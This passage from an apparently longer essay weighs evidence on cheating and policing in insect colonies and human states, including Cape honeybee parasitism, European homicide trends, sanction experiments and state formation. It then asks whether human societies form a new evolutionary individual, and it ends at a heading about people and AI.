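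Theoretical models also give conflicting results. Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, ran simulations in which helping often spread faster when females mated with several males, because a varied brood was more likely to include at least one helper. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, revisited a genetic model that had shown no consistent effect of monogamy. They allowed genes to make workers partly or completely sterile, considered a wider range of conditions, and found that monogamy promotes altruistic sterility.

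The most recent dispute is over whether mothers could have forced their daughters to help. In a 2024 model by Rees-Baylis and colleagues, mothers who underfed some offspring could cause helping to evolve even when females mated with several males. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, replied that the monogamy hypothesis had only ever concerned permanent castes, in which an individual becomes a queen or a worker before adulthood. The model was based on halictid bees, which never evolved such castes. He accepts that mothers may manipulate helpers in simpler societies but denies that their coercion can establish unconditional, lifelong helping.

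*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* takes a middle position. In its model, eusociality can evolve with double or even triple mating if colonies grow fast enough. But at the growth rate measured in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, eusociality could begin only under single mating, and only if helpers worked for a large enough part of the early season.

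This dispute matters for the guardian because a mother that forces her offspring to help is a central authority creating a society through coercion. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, who emphasize coercion in modern colonies, found little evidence that it had a significant role in the origin of eusociality. They add that if coercion were enough to start eusociality, it ought to be more common.

### Anarchistic honeybees

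In 1994 Oldroyd and colleagues described an Australian honeybee colony with a healthy queen in which most of the males were workers' sons, nearly all of them from workers that shared one father. Biologists call such colonies anarchistic. The workers' eggs escape policing, possibly because they carry a chemical that mimics whatever marks a queen's eggs.

Anarchistic colonies are rare, probably for several reasons. A successful anarchist has to develop her ovaries despite the signals from the queen and brood, and lay eggs that other workers accept. Either trait is of little use without the other. When a queen has ten or more mates, the daughters of one male that carries the necessary genes are usually a small minority of her workers. A colony that raises many sons of workers also has less food and labor for producing new workers, so it should do worse than its neighbors.

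When a honeybee colony loses its queen and cannot replace her, its workers stop removing each other's eggs and raise a last batch of males before the colony dies. Workers of two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, take advantage of this lapse in policing by entering unrelated colonies in this condition and laying their own eggs there. The damage they do is limited because these colonies are already dying.

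### The Cape honeybee clone

The Cape honeybee lives near the southern coast of South Africa. Its workers have the unusual ability to lay unfertilized eggs that develop into daughters. Two of the cells produced by meiosis fuse, which restores the double set of chromosomes. A worker can therefore found a line of females that are nearly copies of herself.

This removes much of the genetic reason for policing. A sister's daughter produced this way carries only the sister's genes, so other workers are as closely related to her as to a new daughter of the queen. In *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002) tested three Cape colonies and reported that one did not police. In other tests, Cape workers removed worker-laid eggs faster than queen-laid ones, though colonies varied. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism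 in Honeybees* reports that workers in the Cape honeybee's native range seldom reproduce while their colony has a queen, but do so more often when she dies or when the colony is producing swarms.

After beekeepers moved Cape honeybee colonies to northern South Africa in 1990, into the range of another subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, Cape workers began to invade and kill the colonies that beekeepers kept there (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002, *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*). Some invaders drift into the wrong hive, some seek out new colonies, and some join swarms that later merge with a host colony (Neumann and Hepburn, 2002, *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)*). The guards at the entrance do not single them out, according to *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers (Apis mellifera capensis)*,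 by Beekman, Wossler and colleagues.

Once inside, the invaders develop their ovaries even though a queen is present, and often produce a scent like a queen's. The host workers do not remove the invaders' eggs. The daughters that hatch do not forage, so the host workers feed a growing number of bees that bring in no food. At some point the host queen is lost. The colony then shrinks and dies, and the surviving parasites move to other colonies.

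This parasitism has destroyed thousands of colonies a year. All the parasites in the range of *scutellata* descend from a single worker and have spread over about 275,000 square kilometers, according to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*. Invaders also compete with each other to reproduce, which favored the most dominant line. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* compares the Cape honeybee to transmissible cancers. Both are close relatives of their hosts, which helps them get past defenses that would stop a more distantly related species.

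The clone destroys the colonies it lives on, so it lasts only as long as it can reach new ones. Beekeepers may have made this easier by keeping many hives close together and moving them around. Host colonies have some resistance, which can increase with repeated infection. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* reports that queens can also restrain parasitic workers by affecting the workers' mandibular gland secretions, which produce the queen-like scent. None of these defenses has eliminated the clone. Policing had worked well against a colony's own workers, but it failed against the clone because colony members did not recognize the eggs of this close relative as a threat.

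### An ant whose cheaters do not work

The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* normally has no queens. All the workers lay unfertilized eggs that develop into daughters. They lay eggs and care for the brood when young, and forage when older. Some colonies also contain larger ants that lay more eggs and do almost no work. Dobata and colleagues showed in 2009 that these larger ants are genetically distinct from the workers.

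In laboratory experiments that Dobata and Tsuji published in 2013, the cheaters survived better and reproduced more than the workers they lived with. But groups of only cheaters produced no offspring, because none of them cared for the brood. This matches the earlier example of two groups of cooperators and cheaters.

In 2011 Dobata and colleagues found that the cheaters in one field population belonged to a single lineage. They estimated that it had lasted between 200 and 9,200 generations, although cheaters that ruin their colonies ought to disappear quickly. The lineage survives by moving to other colonies before its hosts collapse. The researchers think it has not destroyed the whole population because its members move only short distances, so colonies farther away can escape and later replace the ones that die. The population survives without defeating its cheaters, but only because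 it consists of many separate colonies.

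## How states suppress violence among their members

Human groups also restrain members who would gain at the others' expense, and for most of human history they did so without a state. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied how small bands of hunter-gatherers remain roughly equal. In other apes, a few individuals dominate the rest. Boehm argued that in hunter-gatherer bands, the ordinary members jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them, an arrangement he called a reverse dominance hierarchy.

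Hunter-gatherer bands increase the pressure on an offender in steps. According to *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022), band members begin by teasing someone who boasts or fails to share, and they stop when he does. If that doesn't work, they shun him. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari Desert, people belittle the meat a good hunter brings home to "cool his heart and make him gentle". Boehm also collected cases in which a band killed a man who kept bullying or murdering others.

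Weapons may have made this possible. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) describes Paul Bingham's hypothesis that early humans, who could throw far better than other primates, used this ability against bullies in their own groups. Several people throwing stones from a distance can subdue a stronger man with little risk to themselves. In Frank's model, policing spreads more easily when it is less risky for those who do it.

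As in a honeybee colony, most members of a forager group restrain the few without a leader. But foragers seem better at preventing domination than killing. The anthropologist Richard Lee counted 22 killings among the Ju/'hoansi of one area over about 50 years, or roughly 29 per 100,000 people a year, several times the current rate in the United States. Many of these killings were part of feuds, in which a victim's relatives killed in revenge.

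### Specialist enforcers

A state leaves enforcement to specialists, such as police, judges and soldiers, and pays them from taxes. In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as an organization that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. People may still defend themselves, but only where the law allows it. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022), citing the political scientist James Scott, says that most people came to live under centralized government only around the 17th century.

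States pay for policing with taxes, whereas in Frank's model the individuals who do the policing bear the burden themselves. But someone then has to make people pay the taxes. In laboratory versions of this arrangement, a common fund for punishment emerges only if it also punishes people who refuse to contribute.

A ruler can hire more police as the population grows, so central enforcement can extend to millions of people, whereas a queen insect's policing works best in small colonies. Central enforcement also gives the enforcers far more power over other people than any worker bee has over her nestmates.

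Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) makes the classic argument for accepting a state's power to suppress violence. Where no common power keeps the peace, even people who only want to be left alone have a reason to attack first, because their neighbors may be planning to attack them. Everyone would be safer if everyone gave up force, but nobody can safely do so alone. Hobbes concluded that people should agree to obey a sovereign strong enough to punish whoever breaks the peace. He thought that the sovereign makes no promise to its subjects in return, and that dividing its power would lead back to civil war. He also noted that sovereigns themselves still live without a common power over them, as their subjects once did, and the case for a global guardian extends his reasoning to them.

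### Homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

If Hobbes was right, killing should have become rarer as states grew stronger. The longest record comes from Europe. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combines national statistics with about 390 local estimates that historians derived from court rolls, coroners' reports and lists of banished offenders. In London in 1278, for example, royal judges reviewed 145 killings from the previous 25 years. The city had about 40,000 inhabitants, so the rate was around 15 per 100,000 a year. Most of these killings began as quarrels.

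| Period | Average homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

The early figures are rough, but their errors are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold fall. Court records miss many killings. In late medieval and early modern Amsterdam, perhaps only a tenth of killings brought a suspect to court, so the true early rates may have been higher. Better medicine explains part of the fall, because doctors can now save people who would once have died of their wounds. In mid-19th-century New York, about half of homicide victims lived more than a day after the attack, and modern hospitals could save most such patients. But even if half of the 15th-century victims would survive today, the rate would still have been about 20. Most of the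 fall happened before 1800, when doctors could do little for the wounded.

Homicide fell mainly because men stopped killing each other in public. Women's share of victims rose from 7 percent between the 13th and 16th centuries to 27 percent in the 18th because the number of male victims fell much faster. The upper classes seem to have given up violence before everyone else. Courts also changed how they treated killings over insults. In late 14th-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen fatally stabbed another butcher who had insulted his family. The judges called it an honorable manslaughter, and Oechen paid a fine to the victim's family and went on living respectably. By the 17th century, courts across the continent treated such a killing as a crime against public order and punished it themselves.

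Many historians explain the decline with a theory that the sociologist Norbert Elias developed in the 1930s. He argued that as kings took control of violence, nobles had to win favor at court through good manners instead of fighting, and other classes gradually copied them. Trade also made people depend on more and more strangers, which rewarded those who could control their tempers. Elias claimed that policing eventually changed people's dispositions in Europe, whereas in the earlier example of cooperators and cheaters it changed only the outcome.

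Eisner accepts that homicide broadly fell as states grew, but he doubts that force explains the fall. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central government, and in England, which had few armed men to enforce the law. Medieval and early modern Italian cities had one policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, a range that includes today's European Union average, yet they remained violent. Between 1880 and 1884 the district of Palermo still had 45 homicides per 100,000 people a year, compared with fewer than 4 in the district of Milan. The historian Randolph Roth found that killings in colonial New England dropped suddenly without stronger courts or better policing, at a time when wars had united the colonists.

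Eisner concludes that the decline fits the spread of trust, and of governments that people regarded as legitimate, better than coercion. His later article *Modernity Strikes Back* adds that violence rose again across the Western world between about 1960 and 1990, even though these states had kept their monopoly on force. He again prefers a cultural explanation. A monopoly on force probably helps keep the peace, but how much seems to depend on whether people accept it, and they might not accept an imposed guardian.

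### Choosing to live under sanctions

In 2006 the economists Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under enforcement if they could compare it with the alternative. They recruited 84 participants and put them in groups of 12. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose to join a community with sanctions or one without. They then received 20 tokens, which they could keep or contribute to a common project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among the community's members. In a community of 12, a contributor got back only about 0.13 of each token, so each person earned the most by keeping everything, although they all earned more if everyone contributed than if no one did.

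Participants then received another 20 tokens. In the community with sanctions, they could see what the others had contributed and could spend each token either to take three tokens from another member or to give that member one.

Most participants avoided the sanctions at first, but by the last round 93 percent had moved to the community that had them. Its members contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and finished the round with 51, while members of the other community contributed 3.2 and finished with 42. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European countries. The result met all their criteria in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford only 64 percent of participants ended up in the community with sanctions, and in Warsaw its members did not earn significantly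 more than the others.

The community with sanctions won because people could see how both communities were doing and move between them. This is a kind of selection between groups, which couldn't happen if there were only one community. Members punished each other directly, so the experiment supports policing but doesn't show that anyone needs to be in charge of it.

Peers can also punish people who cooperate. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The students played ten rounds in fixed groups of four that they could not leave. Again, each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In every city, some students punished others who had contributed less than themselves. In several cities, students also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which the researchers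 call antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat, Oman.

Revenge seems to be part of the reason. Students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round tended to punish high contributors more in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it. Where antisocial punishment was common, it removed the benefit of allowing punishment. Average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 percent in the most cooperative. Antisocial punishment was more frequent in countries with a weak rule of law and greater tolerance of tax evasion and similar cheating. This is only a correlation among groups of students, but it is consistent with Eisner's view that enforcement works best among people who already accept the rules.

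Central enforcement may prevent antisocial punishment. The economist Ernst Fehr and a coauthor found that such punishment almost vanished when a judge made the decisions for the group. But a judge in a laboratory experiment has no army and cannot stay in office by force.

### War and the growth of states

If people gain so much from enforcement, states might have formed because their members wanted the benefits. They might also have formed because organized societies defeated their neighbors, or because one class used the state to control another. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested these explanations against each other using Seshat, a database of 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE.

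The researchers used each society's characteristics in one century to predict its size, the number of levels in its hierarchies and how specialized its government was a century later. They tried 17 predictors, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, cereal crops and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, in more than 100,000 combinations. The spread of iron weapons and cavalry was the strongest predictor. The general level of military technology, the productivity of farming and the time since farming began also improved the predictions, while the other explanations received little or no support. The best models that replaced warfare with public works, trade and other services were 23 to 63 points worse on a standard measure of fit, where a gap of 10 is normally decisive.

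In each major region of Eurasia, the largest empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. Farming seems to have been necessary for large states but not sufficient, since 23 percent of the regions where it was common by 500 BCE had produced no large state by 1500 CE.

These results fit the idea that selection between wholes favored societies that could organize large numbers of people. They provide less evidence about peace within those societies, since a conqueror can make a society larger without making its members more cooperative. They also concern the growth of states more than their beginnings. According to the newsletter article *The Origins of States*, public works such as food stores, irrigation or roads came before the state in every region where the first states arose. In Egypt and the Kachi Plain of Pakistan, signs of conflict between groups appear only afterward.

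Historians have also criticized the database. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues examined the data behind an earlier Seshat study, which had argued that large societies came before moralizing gods. They found that research assistants without specialist knowledge had done most of the coding, and that no named expert had checked the entries for 63 percent of the societies. For one region of China, 110 entries on religion rested on 16 separate observations, which the assistants had copied from one dynasty to the next. Beheim, Willard and colleagues pointed out that 61 percent of the values for moralizing gods were missing and that the Seshat researchers had treated the gaps as evidence that such gods were absent. The Seshat researchers retracted the study and later published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global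 historical data*. They said that the main findings had hardly changed.

The test of warfare is probably more reliable, because swords and armor survive better than evidence of beliefs. But copied entries could still distort it, because they make each century look like the one before, and part of the model's accuracy comes from that resemblance. The model explains about 90 percent of the variation in the three outcomes, but only 58 to 71 percent without the terms for a society's own past.

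### The state as a successful predator

A harsher view is that states began as a form of organized crime. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1985 that European rulers behaved much like racketeers. They eliminated rivals and protected the people who paid them, though part of what people paid for was protection from the rulers themselves. The rulers used the money to fight more wars.

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a bandit might protect the people he robs. Roving bandits take everything they find, because the next gang will take whatever they leave, so people have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit settles in one place and monopolizes theft there. If he takes only part of each harvest, people have a reason to plant again, and he gains by keeping other thieves away. Olson pointed to China in the 1920s, where many people preferred a warlord who taxed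 them heavily to the roving gangs he had defeated.

A stationary bandit's self-interest leads him to provide some order, but he takes more and provides less than his subjects would choose. People work less as they lose more, so suppose a village's harvest is worth 100 × (1 − *t*), where *t* is the share the bandit takes. His income is 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*), which is highest when he takes half. He then gets 25 and leaves the villagers with 25. He also gets half of any increase in the harvest, so he will spend 1 on guards or roads only if this raises the harvest by at least 2. The villagers together would gain from spending 1 on anything that raised it by more than 1.

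A ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to stay in power. If he can either tax a cow's owner 10 a year or seize the cow and sell it for 100, taxing brings in more only if he keeps control for more than ten years.

The eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo offers an unusual chance to test these ideas, because the government lost control of much of it in the 1990s and armed groups took over. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) compiles a yearly record of armed groups in 650 locations since 1995 and examines what happened when the prices of two minerals rose. In 2000, demand from electronics manufacturers pushed the price of coltan from $90 to $590 per kilogram. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide. Armed groups settled at the mines, taxed the output and protected the miners.

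The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. Miners can easily conceal gold, so the armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their earnings. There they sold work permits, taxed individuals and food markets, and set up administrations and courts. One militia, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages by 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults. It had its own anthem, took a census, punished theft and sexual offenses, and set its business tax to compete with the government's rate.

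Households were better off under a stationary bandit if he belonged to a local militia or the Congolese army, but they gained nothing from outside groups. Self-interest alone was apparently not enough to make the bandits useful, and ties to the people they taxed also mattered.

Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues (2025) found in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that when a military operation stopped rebels from taxing villages, the same rebels began to plunder them, as Olson's argument predicts. Plunder did not increase where the government negotiated with rebels instead, but negotiating damaged the government's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

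James Scott applied a similar view to the earliest states in his 2017 book *Against the Grain*. People in the Middle East lived in settled farming communities for several thousand years before states appeared, so farming did not make states inevitable. Scott argued that states arose where people grew grain because grain is easy to tax. It ripens above ground at a predictable time, and a collector can measure, store and transport it. Cassava and other root crops can stay hidden in the soil until a family needs them. Early states also relied on captives and forced labor, and Scott suspected that some of their walls kept taxpayers in as well as enemies out. Disease, failed harvests and flight could quickly bring these states down. The Third Dynasty of Ur, in what is now Iraq, lasted only about a century. Scott thought many people may have been healthier and freer after such a collapse.

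The link with grain has found some support. The economist Joram Mayshar (2019) and his coauthors note that many regions with productive farming but no complex hierarchy relied on roots and tubers. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated the order in which their customs changed. Grain farming most likely came before states, and it also predicted taxation. Irrigation and other intensive farming were as likely to follow a state as to precede it. Opie and Atkinson caution that these conclusions depend on their model's assumptions and that some samples were small.

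Turchin and colleagues found no such effect of cereals, but they were predicting how far societies grew, while Opie and Atkinson asked whether a state formed at all. Taxable grain may have mattered more in forming states and warfare more in their later growth. The two explanations also work together, since a ruler who can tax grain can feed an army and conquer people who have neither. But military competition favors whatever helps states win wars, which includes forced labor and conscription as well as peace at home.

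### When the enforcers cheat

Police, soldiers and rulers can cheat as other people do, and they are better armed. Their most common form of cheating is petty corruption. When officers take bribes to ignore offences, everyone else has less reason to obey the law. In a survey of 35 African countries for a 2019 Transparency International report, more than one in four people who had used public services said they had paid a bribe in the previous year, and 47 percent of respondents thought that most or all police officers were corrupt.

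Bachus (2021) examined two large operations by the Congolese army against rebels in North Kivu province. The army's official task was to restore the government's monopoly on force, but Bachus argues that it instead paid for the loyalty of various militias and used its public authority to build patronage networks alongside them.

Soldiers armed well enough to defeat every other threat to a state are also armed well enough to take over its government. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

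The worst abuse is mass killing, which the homicide statistics leave out. In 1994 the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments had killed about 169 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987, including deaths from deliberate starvation and forced labor. That is roughly 70 deaths per 100,000 people a year worldwide, well above the average homicide rate in any century of Eisner's table. Other scholars consider Rummel's total much too high, but even a quarter of it would give a rate of about 18, compared with 1.4 for ordinary homicide in 20th-century Europe.

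These deaths were concentrated under a few governments. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of the population in less than four years, through execution, overwork and hunger. Homicide at the rate of 15th-century Europe would have taken nearly 500 years to kill the same share. A monopoly on force can therefore greatly reduce everyday violence while making the worst outcome much worse.

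### What has restrained them

Constitutions divide power among enforcers to restrain them. In 1788 James Madison defended the separate branches of the proposed American government by arguing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that each branch should have both a motive and the means to stop the others. Similarly, the body's regulatory T cells restrain the T cells that attack. Division works only if each side controls something the other needs. Since 1689, for example, English law has forbidden the monarch to levy taxes or keep an army in peacetime without the consent of Parliament. Dictators also divide their forces, often by creating a separate guard to watch the army, although this tends to make the army worse at fighting.

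Independent Media Institute's *Scale raises the ceiling* (2026) describes a study of 31 premodern societies in which the concentration of power was only weakly related to population size and more strongly related to the ruler's source of revenue. Rulers who lived on mines, long-distance trade, forced labor or war held more power than those who depended on taxes from the general population. Taxpayers can bargain with a ruler who needs their money, but perhaps not with a guardian that could support itself.

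People can also restrain a ruler by leaving, but only if he cannot close the border and they have somewhere else to go. Foragers walk away from a bully, and the early farmers Scott describes fled from tax collectors. Between 1949 and 1961 more than 2.5 million people, about one in seven, left East Germany. Its government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in, instead of trying to govern in a way that made them want to stay.

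People who cannot leave a state may revolt. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Large peaceful crowds are more likely to win over soldiers and police, who may have friends or relatives in the crowd. A ruler's power has so far depended on other people being willing to carry out his orders.

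Finally, rival states limit what a government can do to its own people. A ruler who ruins the country risks losing the next war, and a neighbor can shelter his opponents. But the same rivalry produces the wars that a guardian is supposed to prevent. In Cambodia, a rival state ended the Khmer Rouge's killing. The regime had closed the borders and crushed a revolt in the east. It had also repeatedly attacked villages in Vietnam. Vietnam invaded in December 1978, mainly for its own security, and drove the Khmer Rouge from the capital within two weeks.

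## Whether human societies have made a major transition

A state can restrain its members without being a new individual, just as the bobtail squid controls its bacteria without merging with them. Whether states count as major transitions affects the case for a global guardian, because if they belong in the same series as genomes, bodies and insect colonies, a world authority looks like the next step.

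People have long compared societies to organisms. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* mentions Plato's *Republic*, Hobbes's *Leviathan* and the 19th-century sociologist Herbert Spencer. Biologists now know enough about how single cells evolved into multicellular organisms, and solitary insects into colonies, to test the comparison.

### A modern state against the criteria

After a complete transition, the parts no longer reproduce independently, the whole reproduces, new wholes inherit traits from the ones that produced them, and little conflict remains among the parts. A honeybee colony meets all four conditions. A worker cannot found a colony, colonies multiply by swarming, a new colony resembles the old one because its bees come from the same family, and worker policing limits conflict.

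People in a modern state depend on strangers for food, tools and medicine, and few could raise a child without that help. But they don't depend on any particular society. A family that moves from Portugal to Canada can have children there, whereas a liver cell cannot move to another body. States also have no sterile caste. Even China's one-child policy, which lasted from about 1980 to 2015, limited how many children couples had but did not reserve reproduction for a few of them.

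Most states leave no offspring, though some split, as Czechoslovakia did in 1993, and European empires founded colonies that later became states. There are also only about 200 states.

When states do have offspring, they can pass on traits. Australia and Canada, for example, kept English common law and parliamentary government. But states also copy states they did not descend from, as Japan did in the 1890s when it based much of its civil code on German and French law. An animal, by contrast, cannot replace its genes halfway through life with those of a more successful neighbor. Copying helps states adapt quickly, but it also lets a useful law spread even if the state that invented it leaves no offspring, in which case selection acts on the law more than on the state.

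Even a state with little conflict in the everyday sense can have a lot in the biological sense, because people who cheat can gain reproductively. A tax evader can spend the money on his own children, while a liver cell cannot divert resources to offspring of its own. A modern state therefore does not fully meet any of the four conditions, though its members depend on each other enough that it comes close to meeting part of the first.

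### Genes or culture

Some of the disagreement about human societies comes from using one term for both new kinds of individual and new systems of inheritance, which Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*. Language clearly gave humans a new way to pass on information, so Szathmáry can keep human societies on his list while concluding that human groups are "too transitory" for a transition in a purely biological sense.

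In *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition*, Stearns (2007) asked whether humans had begun to change from individuals into parts of groups and then stopped. According to *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021), he reasoned that trade and migration weaken selection between groups, because trade makes each group's success depend on the others and migration makes groups genetically alike.

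Very little migration is enough to do this. In a standard model by the geneticist Sewall Wright, the share of genetic variation that lies between groups eventually settles at about

1/(1 + 4*M*)

where *M* is the number of migrants each group takes in per generation. One migrant leaves 20 percent of the variation between groups, and ten leave 2.4 percent. A state of 10 million people that takes in 1 percent of its population each generation has 100,000 migrants, which leave 0.00025 percent. Selection between such states has almost no genetic differences to act on.

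The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson is more confident that a transition occurred. In an essay for Prosocial World, he writes that human evolution has "all the hallmarks of a major transition". In his account, the transition happened only once among primates, and cooperation allowed humans to spread across the planet. Cultural competition between groups later made societies far larger. But Wilson thinks the transition is incomplete because selection within groups continues.

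Wilson also uses a less demanding test than West and colleagues. In *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions*, he and two coauthors wrote that a transition occurs when selection between groups outweighs selection within them. The earlier example of cooperators and cheaters meets this test, even though all the individuals reproduced independently and neither group resembled an organism.

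Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016), in *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, argue that human societies "largely meet the criteria" for a major transition. They point to language, the division of labor and the many levels of organization in large societies. They divide the change into four smaller transitions, which produced the hunter-gatherer way of life, language, farming and states.

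Some researchers attribute the growth of large societies to institutions, meaning the rules that people negotiate and the process of negotiating them. In medieval Europe, for example, a trader could pay to register a complaint with a judge when a partner cheated, and other traders could pay to check a partner's record before making a deal. The judges could not collect fines by force, but traders paid anyway because a bad record would lose them future business. This explains how strangers can cooperate without being related. It also suggests that they can do so without becoming parts of a new individual, since each trader was still pursuing his own interests.

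Waring and Wood try to reconcile these views by arguing that culture is replacing genes as the main human system of inheritance. Genes take two or three decades to pass from one generation to the next, while a person can learn something and teach it within seconds. Because much of culture belongs to groups, they think the cultural group is also replacing the individual as the main unit of adaptation.

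Culture can also solve a problem before genes do. Caesarean sections save women and babies who would otherwise die in childbirth, which weakens selection against genes that make birth difficult. A daughter born this way is slightly more likely to need the operation herself, and so to depend on hospitals and medical training that only a group can provide. Waring and Wood add that migration need not stop a cultural transition, because groups can mix genetically and remain culturally distinct.

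But the importance of culture does not make the group a new individual. Caesarean sections spread around the world because doctors learned from each other across borders, not because the societies that developed them produced more societies. Waring and Wood reply that groups can compete without anyone dying and that people can belong to several groups at once. They accept that corporations and nations overlap completely, which makes it hard to say which of them would be the new individual. They suggest that stronger competition between groups might make the boundaries line up and harden. On their account, more competition might therefore take the transition further, but a guardian's purpose is to restrain such competition.

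### Twelve thousand years of growth

In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) used archaeological and historical records to track three possible signs of a transition: the size of the largest independent society, the number of occupations, and how hard it was for members to leave and survive on their own. All three had increased in earlier transitions to bodies and insect colonies.

| Society | People | Occupations |
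|---|---|---|
| Old Stone Age foragers | Hundreds, in bands of 25 to 40 | 2 to 4 |
| Uruk, in Mesopotamia, over 5,000 years ago | About 40,000 at its peak | More than 10 |
| Ancient Egypt, about 4,000 years ago | More than 1 million | More than 60 |
| Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Largest states today | More than 1 billion | Thousands |

Early farmers could still leave and start an independent society, as Polynesians did when they settled Rapa Nui (Easter Island) in the 12th or 13th century. Carmel thinks this became almost impossible for city dwellers, because no small group had all the skills it needed. Carmel proposes from these trends that human society is now undergoing a transition, although it is at an early stage and states still collapse easily.

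Carmel acknowledges that human societies, even those of more than a billion people, still have no members who specialize in reproduction. This is an important difference from bodies and insect colonies, where reproductive specialists are the first to appear, in groups of only hundreds.

The trend in size is also weaker evidence than it seems. Carmel records only the largest society that had existed by each date and leaves out collapses, so the figures cannot fall. Much of the later growth reflects human population growth. About 2,500 years ago the Persian Empire had 17 to 35 million people. If the world then had 100 to 200 million, the empire held between 9 and 35 percent of the world's population. India, the most populous state today, has about 18 percent.

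Carmel offers four predictions that could test the idea. As societies become more complex, they should control their members more, meet more of their basic needs and win a larger share of legal disputes against them, while climate should have less effect on population size. But the first three would also be true of any government that became stronger. None of the predictions tests whether societies reproduce or pass on their traits, so societies might not be new individuals even if all four came true.

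### McShea's reasons for doubt

*Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (McShea, 2023) compares human societies with bodies, insect colonies and colonies of marine animals. McShea does not claim to prove that no human transition has occurred, and describes most of the evidence as impressionistic. The four reasons vary in strength.

One argument against treating human groups as individuals is that people have too many connections across group boundaries. To become an individual, a group must first be distinct, with stronger connections among its members than with outsiders. A cell belongs to only one body, but a person may belong to a family, a profession, a tennis club and a church, each with different members and some with members in other countries. This is a good argument against treating a profession or a club as an individual, but it is weaker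 against states. The United Nations estimated that only 3.7 percent of people lived outside their country of birth in 2024. McShea accepts that measurements might show some groups to be more distinct than they seem.

McShea's strongest objection is that only selection through reproduction produces complex adaptations, although selection can also favor wholes that last longer or grow faster. A stand of aspen trees that spreads from a single root system can test a new mutation only as fast as the affected stem grows, while a population that reproduces can test many variants at once and combine the successful ones. States mostly persist or expand, so selection has had little opportunity to turn them into well-organized individuals. Copying laws and institutions partly makes up for this, but it improves states one feature at a time and does not make them reproduce.

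McShea also finds the human division of labor too flexible to count as a major transition. In the established transitions, a few members specialize in reproduction, which helps keep defective members out of the next generation. If 1 percent of a colony's members were defective, a new colony founded by 100 members chosen at random would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one defective founder. With a single founder, the chance would be 1 percent. Almost any small group of people that includes both sexes could found a new society. People can also change jobs, unlike liver cells, which never become nerve cells.

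These differences show that human societies have not followed the usual path, but not that they are badly organized. McShea suggests that a flexible division of labor may be better than a permanent one. Carmel argues that societies can become more complex when people change their behavior, and so do not need reproductive specialists.

Finally, the parts of a new individual usually become simpler. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes, cells in bodies have fewer internal structures than free-living single cells, and workers of some social insects have no ovaries. Humans have lost nothing comparable, although their brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because states have existed for only about 5,000 years, or roughly 200 generations, which is probably too short a time for people to lose an organ even if a transition had begun.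 McShea also does not address transitions still under way.

According to McShea, humans may not have moved far toward forming a new kind of individual, or they may have done so by such a different route that calling it a major transition could be misleading.

### Could people and AI form a new individual?

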